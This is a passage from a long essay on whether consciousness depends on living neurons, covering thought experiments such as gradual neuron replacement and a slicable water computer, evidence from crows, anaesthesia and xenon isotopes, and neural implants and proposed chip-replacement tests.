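Mogensen's own defence of sudden loss compares experience to writing in pencil. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until no sentence is left, but no sentence ever describes the socks as pale. In the same way, whatever carries Joe's experience might deteriorate while the uniforms go on looking bright red to him, until he sees nothing. Joe would then be right that his experience is of bright red uniforms. The analogy works if the character of an experience depends only on what it represents,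 as some philosophers believe. If its character also depends on whatever does the representing, as the look of a sentence depends on the pencil marks, Joe's experience may be fading.

### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

The replacement arguments also assume that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Schwitzgebel, following Rosa Cao, doubts this. One neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond differently to different chemicals. The lengths of a neuron's branches affect when signals arrive, and small differences in timing can have large effects. Supporting cells and chemicals in the blood also matter. Many changes inside a neuron build up for a long time before they affect its firing. A replacement that copied all this would probably have to be another neuron.

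Chalmers answers that his principle is conditional: if a system has the same functional organisation as a person, it has the same experiences. If silicon can't copy that organisation, silicon systems are irrelevant to whether the principle is true. Mogensen agrees that the principle is compatible with Peter Godfrey-Smith and Cao's proposal that only systems made of cells like ours could be functional duplicates of us.

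The reply protects the principle but makes it much less useful. If only neurons can do what neurons do, the principle will never apply to a silicon brain, and a law that mentioned neurons would make the same predictions as the principle in every case that could actually arise. The surgeon's device would also be at best a rough match for the old tissue. Whether a rough match is good enough depends on how much detail the law requires, which is left open in both arguments. Chalmers requires enough detail to determine everything the system would do. He suggests that the level of neurons is probably detailed enough and that a coarser level might be too.

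Schwitzgebel has another argument, without duplicates, that experience doesn't depend on the fine details of our biology. The observable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars, and it would be a strange coincidence if only Earth had conscious creatures. Creatures elsewhere that talk, plan and build spaceships probably don't have neurons just like ours. If some of them are conscious, our kind of neuron isn't necessary for consciousness. But Schwitzgebel admits that evolution might give such creatures everywhere some feature that silicon chips lack, so we can learn little from the argument about whether chips could be conscious.

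### Slicing a computer made of water

The Slicing Problem, a more recent case, creates difficulties for the view that only the computation matters. It describes a computer that runs on water. In one of its gates, two jets point at each other above a cup. If both are on, they collide and the water drops into the cup and flows out. If only one is on, the water shoots past the cup. Enough gates of this and similar kinds could carry out any computation, including whichever one a computational functionalist thinks is sufficient for pain.

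Every pipe and gate in this computer is deep enough for a thin sheet to slide in and divide the water into a front half and a back half. Pressing a button inserts the sheet everywhere at once. On each side of the sheet, the jets still collide and drop as they did before, so there are now two computers running the same computation, using the same total amount of water as before. Neither affects the other, and dye added at the front never reaches the back. Pressing the button again removes the sheet.

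A computational functionalist has to say how many subjects are in pain before and after:

- If one subject becomes two, anyone can double the number of sufferers by pressing a button, without adding any matter, and more sheets would make more of them.
- If there is still only one, two machines that have no effect on each other share a single experience, and presumably would still share it on different continents.
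- If there were two all along, it is hard to see why there weren't three, or a thousand, since the sheets could have gone anywhere.

The same problem arises for integrated information theory if the pipes affect one another in the way the theory requires.

None of these answers is contradictory. People already accept that two computers can run the same program, so counting two subjects after the slice is only a small further step. Biological views may have a similar problem, since we can imagine a brain in which every neuron has a duplicate beside it doing the same job, and then imagine separating the two sets. The case mainly shows that a law linking computations to experiences would be incomplete without a rule for counting the systems that carry out those computations.

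Nick Bostrom answers the fading argument with the idea of an amount of experience. He proposes that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original but there is less of it, in the way that there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen replies that this only postpones the problem. If the quality stays the same all the way to Robot, then Robot is conscious, and if it stays the same until the last step, experience vanishes suddenly.

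### Why the cases don't supply the law

Someone who had never heard of nuclear fission could easily picture a mile-wide sphere of enriched uranium, although the laws of nature rule it out. What people can imagine depends on their concepts and doesn't reveal laws they haven't discovered. Chalmers agrees, so he argues about what is plausible under the actual laws rather than relying on what is conceivable.

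But judgements of plausibility also need evidence. By the early twentieth century, physicists knew that metals conduct electricity better as they get colder, but they disagreed about what would happen near absolute zero. Some expected a metal's resistance to fall steadily to zero, some expected it to level off, and Lord Kelvin thought it might rise again. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about 4 degrees above absolute zero and found that its resistance vanished abruptly. The physicists had guessed wrong despite years of measurements on real metals, and nobody has any measurements of what happens to experience when silicon replaces neurons.

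Our intuitions about minds come from people and familiar animals. Schwitzgebel makes this point about Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. A book that listed a reply to every possible five-minute message would need about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ pages, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but most people picture an ordinary thick book. Perhaps nothing in the room would understand Chinese, but an intuition based on that picture is not a good reason to think so.

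The way a thought experiment is told can also affect what readers conclude from it. Searle's patient wants to shout, so readers assume that a frightened person is still there, an assumption Chalmers disputes. Chalmers calls Joe fully rational, and readers may not notice that this is true only if being wrong about his own experience doesn't count as a failure of reason. Block describes a billion citizens with radios but not the nation's point of view, if it has one.

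If we already knew the law, we could easily settle these cases. If experience depends on functional organisation alone, Joe sees bright red, and the arguments for fading contain a mistake. If it depends on the chemistry of living neurons, and each part of the brain contributes its own experiences, Joe's colours really do fade, and people in his condition can't judge what they experience. Psychologists could explain that failure as they explain Anton syndrome. The description of Joe fits both laws, so working through it more carefully will not tell us which one is true.

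### What the cases are good for

Chalmers compares his cases to Schrödinger's cat, which quantum mechanics in its simplest form seems to leave both alive and dead until someone looks in the box. Every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for the cat, and some do so less easily than others, though the cat didn't show which interpretation was right. Imagined brains can likewise expose difficulties in theories of consciousness without showing which theory is right.

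| Case | If functional organisation is enough | If experience also requires living neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The nation | The whole system has a person's experiences for an hour | The whole system has none |
| Joe | He sees what the original person saw | His experience has faded or vanished, or there is no fact about it |
| The switch | Red always looks the same | Red may change without the patient noticing |
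| The water computer | One subject may become two | There was never a subject to divide |

Each column contains something hard to believe, and people who defend one view often mention only the problems of the other. The cases also show which claims need outside evidence. The arguments about Joe and the switch depend on how reliably people can judge their own experiences when something changes in the brain, which researchers can study in patients and volunteers. The argument about chips depends on how much of a neuron's activity another device could copy, which engineers can study.

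Imagined minds can also reveal disagreements between people who seemed to agree. Two researchers might both believe that experience requires living neurons, but one thinks the look of red depends on a small area of the visual cortex, and the other, like Mogensen's imagined theorist, thinks it depends on a pattern of activity across the whole brain. The first should expect the surgeon's patient to lose the look of red or to see some other colour, while the second should expect a small silicon part to make no difference.

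## Evidence from living brains that differ in construction

Real brains differ a good deal in how they are built. Birds have no layered cortex, and a few people have grown up without a cerebellum, the part of the brain that holds most of its neurons. Every day, anaesthetists change how certain brain cells work for a few hours. None of these brains is a functional duplicate of an ordinary human one, but researchers can record what they do and may find something they didn't expect, which isn't possible with an imagined brain.

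### Changing one thing at a time

The ideal experiment would change either a detail of a brain's construction or the brain's function, while keeping the other the same.

| What changes | If the experience changes too | If the experience stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A detail, with function the same | The detail matters | The detail does not matter |
| Function, with the detail the same | The function matters | The function does not matter |
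| Both | Either could be responsible | Probably neither matters |

Suppose a drug breaks down some structure inside neurons, and a volunteer who takes it stops seeing colours. The structure itself might matter to colour experience, but if the damaged neurons also stop passing on signals about colour, the missing signals could explain the loss just as well. In that case, someone with a silicon part that passed on those signals might still see colours.

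In the first row of the table, a person's reports are the same whichever column applies. Klatzmann and Doerig raised this difficulty for Type A views, which hold that biology matters even where it makes no difference to processing. Researchers can study only the details that affect function, so most experiments fall in the last row.

An experimenter can sometimes resolve that case by producing the same change in function in another way. Suppose that blocking a certain protein stops a signal, and cooling the tissue stops it too. If both remove the experience, the signal probably matters, and the protein matters only because it carries the signal. If only blocking the protein removes the experience, the protein itself is more likely to be what matters.

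### Crows

Most of the human cortex has six layers of cells. A crow's forebrain has no such layers, but a region called the nidopallium caudolaterale does much of the work that the prefrontal cortex does in people. In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues published recordings from single neurons in this region. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes the task, which two carrion crows learned:

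1. A mark appeared on a screen, often so faint that the crow detected it only some of the time. On other trials there was no mark.
2. The crow waited for a short time.
3. A cue told the crow which response would mean "yes" on that trial and which would mean "no".

The crow could not know until the cue appeared whether it would have to move its head or keep still, so activity during the wait could not be preparation for a particular movement. Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, reports that some neurons signalled the choice the crow was about to make, rather than the mark or the movement. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* describes two stages of activity. An early response peaked about 225 milliseconds after a clearly visible mark appeared. Between about 380 and 1,000 milliseconds, activity depended on whether the crow would report a mark, and some neurons were active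 even when the crow wrongly reported one on a blank screen.

Comparisons of seen and unseen stimuli in people rely on the same reasoning. If the crows saw the mark when they signaled that they did, a law of consciousness can't require a six-layered cortex, which crows lack.

*Neuroscience of animal consciousness* objects that the crows made a perceptual decision, choosing between two responses, but nobody knows whether an experience accompanied it. A smoke alarm with an unreliable sensor also has a part whose state depends on whether the alarm sounds, not on whether there is smoke. The same objection applies to a person pressing a button, but people can also describe what they saw, and each researcher knows from their own case that a human brain has experiences. The evidence from crows lacks both kinds of support.

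It is also unclear how unusual a crow's brain is. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, which introduces a collection of papers from 2025, summarises an argument by Gianmarco Maldarelli and Onur Güntürkün that the sensory areas of a bird's forebrain are organised much like cortex, though they are not cortex. In their own paper, *Conscious birds*, they find that the data on birds so far fit three theories equally well: global workspace theory, integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, which holds that experience requires signals to flow back from later sensory areas to earlier ones as well as forwards. Experience may therefore depend on two-way connections but not on the layers of cortex. Crows can't help test the proposals of Block or Seth, because crow neurons, like ours, are living cells that signal chemically.

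### The cerebellum

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Roughly 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head below the cortex, and only about 16 billion are in the cortex. Yet people who lose much of the cerebellum to a stroke or a tumour still see, hear and feel pain. They become clumsy and their speech slurs, and some have trouble planning or controlling their emotions. About a decade ago, doctors in China described a woman of 24 who had been born without a cerebellum. She had learned to walk and talk late and was unsteady on her feet, but she could describe her symptoms.

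The case counts against any law under which a large mass of living, firing neurons is enough for experience. It counts less against Seth's view, because he holds that life is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient.

The cerebellum and the cortex differ most obviously in their wiring. Signals pass through the cerebellum mostly in one direction, along many similar circuits that have little effect on one another, whereas areas of the cortex constantly exchange signals. In integrated information theory, the cerebellum is rather like the machine described earlier in which each switch copies only itself, so that the whole adds nothing to its parts. A workspace theorist can explain the case equally well by saying that the cerebellum does not broadcast. Because the two differ in function as well as wiring, the comparison belongs in the last row of the table. The cerebellum also has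 types of neuron that the cortex lacks, so the cells aren't a perfect match either.

The argument has another gap, because the woman's words came from the rest of her brain. If a healthy cerebellum had experiences of its own, its owner couldn't report them, and losing it would leave the reports much the same. Few researchers take this possibility seriously, but the patients' testimony can't rule it out. The patients do show that the experiences people ordinarily talk about can continue without the cerebellum.

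### Light in the auditory cortex

Beginning in the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted the signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets. They removed some of the normal targets of fibres from the eye and cut off the signals from the ear to the auditory part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light and formed a map of visual space. Many responded best to edges at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do.

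In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested how such animals behaved, using ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere. They trained the ferrets, using the normal hemisphere, to go to one spout for a reward after a sound and to another after a light. Then they showed a light where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, and the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones using the rewired pathway, although less sharply than with a normal pathway.

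If the ferrets saw the light, a law that activity in the auditory cortex goes with sounds is false, or holds only for brains with the usual connections. Part of Adams's challenge is to explain why activity in one place goes with colours and activity in another with smells. At least part of the answer may be where the signals come from and how they vary, rather than anything special about the tissue.

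However, a ferret cannot report how the light seemed to it. Its choice shows that its brain grouped the new signals with lights rather than sounds, possibly because of their position or timing. The rewired cortex had also developed a different internal organisation, so function changed along with the input. And an area does not always take on the character of its new signals. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the face as if it were on the missing hand, probably because signals from the face have spread into the area that used to serve the hand. The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë called this dominance. They called cases like the ferrets', where the area seems to follow its new input, deference.

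Normal mice learn to fear a sound faster than they learn to fear a light. In 2004, Sur's laboratory reported that mice with visual signals routed through the auditory thalamus learned to fear a light unusually quickly. The auditory route had therefore kept some of its old effects even though it now carried signals from the eyes.

### Anaesthetics and the two ends of a cell

Drugs can change finer details than surgery can. Doctors first publicly demonstrated surgery under general anaesthesia in 1846, but Cockerill (2026), in *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover*, notes that nobody fully understands how the drugs cause unconsciousness without shutting the brain down.

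One proposal concerns pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex, which receive signals at two ends. Signals from the senses arrive near the cell body. Feedback from other areas arrives on the apical dendrite, a long branch that reaches up to the surface of the cortex. In *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2020), Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum used light to activate the far ends of these dendrites in mice. This made the cell bodies fire strongly in awake mice but had little effect under each of three anaesthetics, although the cells could still fire.

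Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron fires 5 times a second when only sensory signals arrive, 2 times when only feedback arrives and 20 times when both do. The high rate signals to the rest of the brain that the feedback matches the sensory input. If an anaesthetic uncouples the dendrite, the neuron fires 5 times a second in response to sensory signals, with or without feedback, so that signal is lost. *Information theoretic evidence for layer- and frequency-specific changes in cortical information processing* interprets the effect this way, and suggests that the brain then can't keep its model of the world consistent with sensory input.

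The detail thus changed the function. But a chip could follow the same rule for combining signals, so the result fits both a law about dendrites and a law about combining feedback with sensory signals. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents*, a study from January 2026, notes that switching off a part of the thalamus with another drug also uncouples the dendrites. Suzuki and Larkum got the same result when they blocked certain receptors for chemical signals. Since several chemically different interventions uncouple the dendrites, it is more likely that the coupling matters rather than any one molecule. But switching off one part of the thalamus is a local change, and the experiment measured how the cells behaved, not whether the mice were still conscious.

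The January 2026 study extends the work to sevoflurane, a common anaesthetic, and finds that it quiets the same type of neuron through a particular potassium channel. Alternatively, the uncoupling of dendrites may be only one of several effects that together cause unconsciousness. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) reviews evidence that anaesthetics also act directly on the thalamus. For example, a touch on a rat's whiskers normally produces a lasting response there, but under high concentrations of the anaesthetic isoflurane it produces only a brief one.

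Ketamine raises a further difficulty. The sevoflurane study lists it among the drugs that make the dendrites less excitable, yet people often describe vivid dreams after ketamine anaesthesia, and the study that calibrated the perturbational complexity index counted such people as conscious. If ketamine also uncouples the dendrites in people who are dreaming, the coupling can't be necessary for every experience, though it could still be necessary for perceiving the outside world. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the doses and species differ.

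### Isotopes of xenon

Mice can't say when they lose consciousness, so experimenters usually turn a mouse on its back and see whether it rights itself. A mouse that fails has lost its righting reflex. The test is only an indirect measure of consciousness, since a drug could stop a mouse from turning over without ending its experience.

In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2018) used this test to compare isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas. Isotopes of an element have the same number of electrons and almost identical chemistry, but their nuclei differ. Some xenon nuclei have spin, a quantum property that makes them act like tiny magnets, and others have none. The researchers divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group one isotope with 0.5 per cent isoflurane. The table gives the xenon concentration at which half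 of the mice lost the reflex.

| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed with isoflurane | Xenon needed alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15% | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16% | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22% | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23% | 105% |

The xenon isotopes with spin were about 30 per cent less potent. Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, point out that this difference, if others confirm it, would be hard to explain by chemistry or mass, since xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1 per cent. Li, Lu and colleagues suggested that xenon with spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own effect.

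The figures in the last column are calculated, since no mouse could breathe 105 per cent xenon at normal pressure. They imply that xenon supplied only 21 or 22 per cent of an effective dose in each group (15 is about 21 per cent of 70) and that isoflurane supplied the rest. An unexpected interaction between the two drugs could therefore greatly affect the result.

Other explanations accept the difference and say nothing about xenon joining in conscious processing. Smith, Zadeh-Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, propose that xenon nuclei with spin affect chemical reactions between pairs of electrons. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, object that nobody has found such electron pairs in the places where anaesthetics bind. They suggest instead that spin affects how much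 xenon gets there. Many biological molecules are chiral, which means that they come in a left-handed or right-handed form, like gloves, and living things mostly use only one of the two. In Wang and Ozturk's model, xenon nuclei of one spin direction pass a barrier of such molecules α times as fast as xenon without spin, and those of the other direction pass it more slowly by the same factor, where

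α = exp(ΔE / 2kT)

Here ΔE is the energy difference between the two directions, T is the body's temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Wang and Ozturk chose a ΔE of 50 thousandths of an electron volt, which makes α about 2.55. In the model, nuclei can also change direction once they are inside. Less of the xenon with spin collects at its target, and the dose needed rises by about 50 per cent, close to what the experiment found. The effect disappears if ΔE is below about 20 thousandths of an electron volt, and nobody has measured ΔE for xenon in a brain.

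If this model is right, spin affects anaesthesia only by limiting how much of the drug reaches its target. Wang and Ozturk propose a simple test of whether the isotopes dissolve to different extents in oil. They also warn that every interpretation, including theirs, depends on whether the original result is reproducible. No independent laboratory seems to have published a repetition in the eight years since, so the xenon result is a weak basis for including nuclear spin in a law of consciousness.

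### A drug that binds to microtubules

Microtubules are hollow protein tubes that give a cell its shape and carry materials around inside it. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that they also produce consciousness. In their theory, quantum states spread across many microtubules and then collapse after a time

t = ħ / E

where ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics and E is an energy that grows with the amount of matter involved. Each collapse is a moment of experience. The formula has the simplicity that Schaffer asks of a basic law, but Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, point out that it doesn't say which collapses would go with the look of red.

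The theory predicts that anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, and that drugs that stabilise microtubules should delay anaesthesia. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They repeatedly placed each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex, before and after an injection of epothilone B, a stabilising drug. After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, and seven of the eight were slower.

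The main weakness is that every session with the drug came after every session without it, and rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues put the effect of tolerance at 40 seconds at most, too little to explain a delay of 69. But when they left out eight extreme measurements, the delay was probably between about 13 and 43 seconds, which is not clearly more than tolerance could produce. In four other rats that never received the drug, the time rose by 69 seconds over about 70 days, though that was much longer than the drug phase of the main experiment. They note that their estimates of tolerance were inconsistent and sometimes negative, so tolerance may have contributed nothing. A group of rats given dummy injections on the same schedule would have shown how much of the delay was due to tolerance.

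In a follow-up, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, Li, You and colleagues (2025) gave mice one of several drugs for at least two weeks, gave other mice salt water, and then raised the concentration of isoflurane in steps. A lower figure in the table means that the mice were more sensitive to isoflurane.

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane at which half lost the reflex | Same figure with salt water |
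|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilises | 0.74% | 0.98% |

The mouse study found that drugs acting on microtubules alter sensitivity to isoflurane. But epothilone D, a close relative of the drug used in rats, made mice easier to anaesthetise, the opposite of the prediction. Paclitaxel changed sensitivity in the predicted direction, but only slightly, and it enters the brain poorly. The study can't really count as a successful replication of the rat study, but it doesn't refute it either, because the species, doses and length of treatment differed. Supporters have still welcomed the results. Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, writes with a co-author in *Conscious active inference II* (2025) that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that such drugs interact with isoflurane, and Ma and Wang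 say that it broadly replicated the effects in rats.

Even a reliable delay would not show that experience takes place in microtubules. A drug that alters them might change how neurons transport materials and so how they signal, a possibility that Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Many other changes affect how easily anesthetics make animals unconscious. *Microglia facilitate and stabilize the response to general anesthesia* reports that mice lacking microglia, the brain's immune cells, are slower to lose consciousness and quicker to wake. In *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025), researchers changed one amino acid in a single protein so that isoflurane no longer activated it. The altered mice behaved and slept normally but resisted isoflurane. This experiment is much cleaner because it changed only one known detail, but learning where an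 anesthetic acts tells us very little about how experience arises.

### Necessary in people and necessary in general

Experiments like these can identify details that matter in brains like ours. If further work confirms that unconsciousness follows whenever pyramidal cells stop combining feedback with sensory signals, doctors could use that fact to monitor patients, and the surgeon would have good reason to make sure the artificial piece of cortex combines signals the same way.

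Even if human consciousness requires pyramidal cells, it would not follow that every conscious system needs them. Klatzmann and Doerig stress the difference between what human consciousness requires and what consciousness requires in general. People depend on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, and pass out when carbon monoxide occupies it. The icefish of the Southern Ocean have no haemoglobin. Their blood carries enough dissolved oxygen because the water is very cold and rich in oxygen. A physiologist who had studied only people might wrongly conclude that all large animals need haemoglobin, when what they need is a supply of oxygen, which haemoglobin is only one way of providing.

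An anaesthetic, like carbon monoxide, stops a part from working without replacing it, so experience would disappear whether it depended on the part itself or only on the job the part does. To show that a detail is not necessary for experience in general, researchers need a system that has experiences without it, as crows may do without a layered cortex. But the less a system resembles a person, the less its behaviour can count as a report of experience. Researchers could instead study people, whose reports are easier to trust, and replace part of the brain with something different that does the same job.

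## Experiments that would put artificial parts into a brain

Surgeons cannot yet replace a working piece of human cortex with an artificial one that does the same job. But they have been connecting electronics to people's nervous systems for decades, and the recipients can report what they hear and see.

### Devices that send signals to living neurons

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses and delivers them to the auditory nerve through a row of electrodes, usually between 12 and 22. In a healthy ear, thousands of hair cells do this work. Many users find that voices sound mechanical at first and more natural after months of practice. Many can follow a conversation on the telephone, though music is harder. A law of consciousness therefore can't require living hair cells for the experience of sound. But the rest of the auditory pathway is still alive, including the nerve, several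 relay stations and the auditory cortex.

Chips in the eye do something similar for sight. *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* describes a chip with 1,500 light-sensitive elements, each with its own electrode. Surgeons placed the chip under the retinas of people with an inherited form of blindness. Three of them could then find bright objects on a dark table. One could also name a fork, a knife and several kinds of fruit, and read words in large letters. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Science Corp now has approval to sell an eye implant in Europe.

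Other devices bypass the eye and stimulate the visual cortex. According to *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface*, Brindley and Lewin implanted electrodes over the right visual cortex of a blind woman in 1968, and she saw light in the left half of her visual field. Later patients described spots of light, called phosphenes, that appeared as soon as the current came on and vanished when it stopped. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes a prototype that formed braille letters from six phosphenes, which the user read with 73 to 85 per cent accuracy. Another blind person could walk between the objects in a room using 64 electrodes, a camera and a processor that picked out edges.

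*Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a more recent case, a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years. Surgeons implanted 96 fine electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. She saw phosphenes from 88 of them, could distinguish two phosphenes whose electrodes were only 0.4 millimetres apart, and learned to recognise letters such as L and O. *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind* reports that monkeys with 1,024 electrodes recognised simple shapes, movement and letters.

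| Device | Electrodes | What users perceived | Living tissue after the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | 12 to 22 | Speech and other sounds | Auditory nerve, relay stations, auditory cortex |
| Chip under the retina | 1,500 | Objects, shades of grey, large letters | Rest of the retina, optic nerve, visual cortex |
| Early cortical implant | 64 | Spots of light, enough to avoid obstacles | Visual cortex |
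| Recent cortical implant | 96 | Spots of light, some letters | Visual cortex |

The vision these implants produce is still crude. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that a third patient has received a wireless cortical implant from the Illinois Institute of Technology, and that its developers compare the result to looking through the holes of a colander. In December 2026, *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* (Delgado, 2026) still described Neuralink's first cortical implant for a blind person as coming "soon". An implant may also alter the brain around it. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes how visual function improved after stimulation of the visual cortex.

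We can't learn from these patients' reports whether experience needs living neurons, because all the devices pass their signals to living cortex. A functionalist and someone who thinks experience depends on the chemistry of neurons should both expect the woman with 96 electrodes to see spots of light. Their predictions would differ only if a device took over the work of the cortex.

### Schneider's chip test

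In 2019 the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a test that would do this. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, explain that Schneider had in mind people who might one day want to exchange their whole brain for silicon chips, and who would first want to know whether the result would have any experiences. The test turns the gradual replacement in Chalmers's fading qualia argument into a medical procedure:

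1. Surgeons install a chip that can do the work of one small region, and temporarily suppress the region's own activity.
2. The subject checks whether any part of their experience has gone missing.
3. If something has, the subject says so and the process stops.
4. If nothing has, the surgeons move on to the next region.
5. If they replace the whole brain and the subject never notices a loss, the chips have passed.

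Schneider thinks that silicon will never copy neurons in every detail, so the chips would match the tissue only at a coarser level. Each chip must be smaller than the smallest region that any theory under test treats as crucial. Any loss should then be gradual, and the subject should still be able to notice it. A single failure might be the engineers' fault, so only a long record of failures would count against silicon itself.

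Udell and Schwitzgebel doubt that passing the test would convince anyone who needed convincing. People who believe a fully silicon person's claim to be conscious don't need the test, while those who don't believe it should also wonder about the same claim when the brain is 90 per cent silicon, or 50 per cent. Schneider relies on the gradual pace of replacement to keep the subject's judgement sound, but Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that gradual change can sometimes lead us into a mistake more easily than sudden change.

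They give a deliberately simple example. Suppose one part of the brain handles introspection. To find out whether you are thirsty, it sends a query to region B, and the signal that comes back leads you to judge that you feel thirst. Now suppose a chip replaces region B. If the chip works as designed, it answers the query much as the tissue would have. You check carefully and conclude that you still feel thirsty, whether or not the chip supports any feeling of thirst.

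Passing the test would therefore show that the chip sends the rest of the brain the signals it needs. Udell and Schwitzgebel see some value in that, because a new brain installed all at once might behave normally while working very differently inside. Replacing the original brain region by region would be a stricter check that the parts work together as before.

### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

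Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, argues in *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024) that a science of consciousness needs natural laws. Watanabe wants researchers to test a proposed law by building a machine that satisfies it, connecting the machine to their own brains and "seeing for ourselves".

A cortical implant won't work for this purpose, since the living cortex it stimulates could be producing the whole experience. Watanabe's solution relies on how the brain divides up vision. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field, but you see a single scene. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry concluded from split-brain patients like those described earlier that each hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness once surgeons cut the main connection between them. If so, each hemisphere can support experience by itself, and the connections only join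 two streams into one.

Watanabe would replace one hemisphere with a machine. His laboratory's page at the University of Tokyo describes a large artificial neural network whose connections would start as a copy of those in a dead person's brain. Engineers would then train the network until it could recognise what it is shown and its activity resembled that of a living brain. Surgeons would cut the three bundles of fibres that join the hemispheres (the corpus callosum and the smaller anterior and posterior commissures) and insert a thin sheet with electrodes on both sides. The sheet would be coated in living tissue so that the cut fibres grow onto it, and it would read signals from the fibres and write signals into them.

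Suppose the machine replaces the right hemisphere. An experimenter shows the subject a tomato in the left visual field, where only the machine receives it. If the subject experiences the tomato, Watanabe would conclude that the machine has a stream of visual consciousness, which has joined the one in the living hemisphere.

This inference assumes that the living hemisphere could not have produced the experience on its own from what came through the sheet. Newer work on split-brain patients makes that assumption less secure. In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But wherever a picture appeared, they could detect it, identify it, and report its position and orientation well above chance. They did equally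 well whether they answered in words, with the left hand or with the right hand, even on trials where they were highly confident. According to the textbooks, they should have been able to describe only what was on the right.

Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves one conscious subject. Two patients are too few to be sure, and information might cross between the hemispheres by other routes, such as deeper parts of the brain. But either explanation is a problem for Watanabe. If one subject can be aware of both halves of the visual field without the corpus callosum, we can't assume that experience of the left half arises in whatever processes that half. And if a little information from other routes is enough for the speaking hemisphere to identify a picture, a little information from a machine might be enough too.

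Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, proposes a stricter criterion. If the machine is conscious, some pair of objects should look different to the subject even though the signals passing through the sheet carry no information that distinguishes them. Watanabe admits that this would violate the laws of physics, but thinks it probably happens in ordinary brains, because we see both halves of a scene in detail while the hemispheres exchange only part of that information. Another explanation is that each hemisphere keeps its own details and supplies them when needed, which requires no new physics.

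The criterion also limits what the subject could tell us. The living left hemisphere produces speech, and if it receives the same signals, ordinary physics implies that it produces the same words. The subject could therefore never report a difference that the signals left out. If a subject did reliably report one, physicists would have to explain how. If not, the artificial hemisphere has the same weakness as the chip test, because the living tissue bases its judgement on whatever the device sends.

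Watanabe has also proposed a version for animals with two living hemispheres. Researchers would replace the connection between the hemispheres with an electronic one that could filter out rapid fluctuations in neural activity. Watanabe thinks these fluctuations are consciousness itself. He would consider it strong support for his view if an animal could match pictures across the two halves of its visual field with the full connection but not with the filtered one. But the experiment would have to rule out the possibility that the fluctuations only carry information the animal needs for the task.

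### A memory with a loop and a memory without one

Both tests have a problem that is easiest to see in a tiny network. Such a network could be a single unit that detects flashes of light. At each step, the unit is on if there is a flash or if it was on at the step before. Its output loops back as one of its inputs, which gives it one bit of memory to record whether there has been a flash yet.

A hypothetical system has four units, A, B, C and D, in a row. A switches on if there is a flash at step 1. B switches on if there is a flash at step 2 or if A was on, and C and D follow the same rule for steps 3 and 4. Each unit passes its result only forward. In this example, the only flash comes at step 2.

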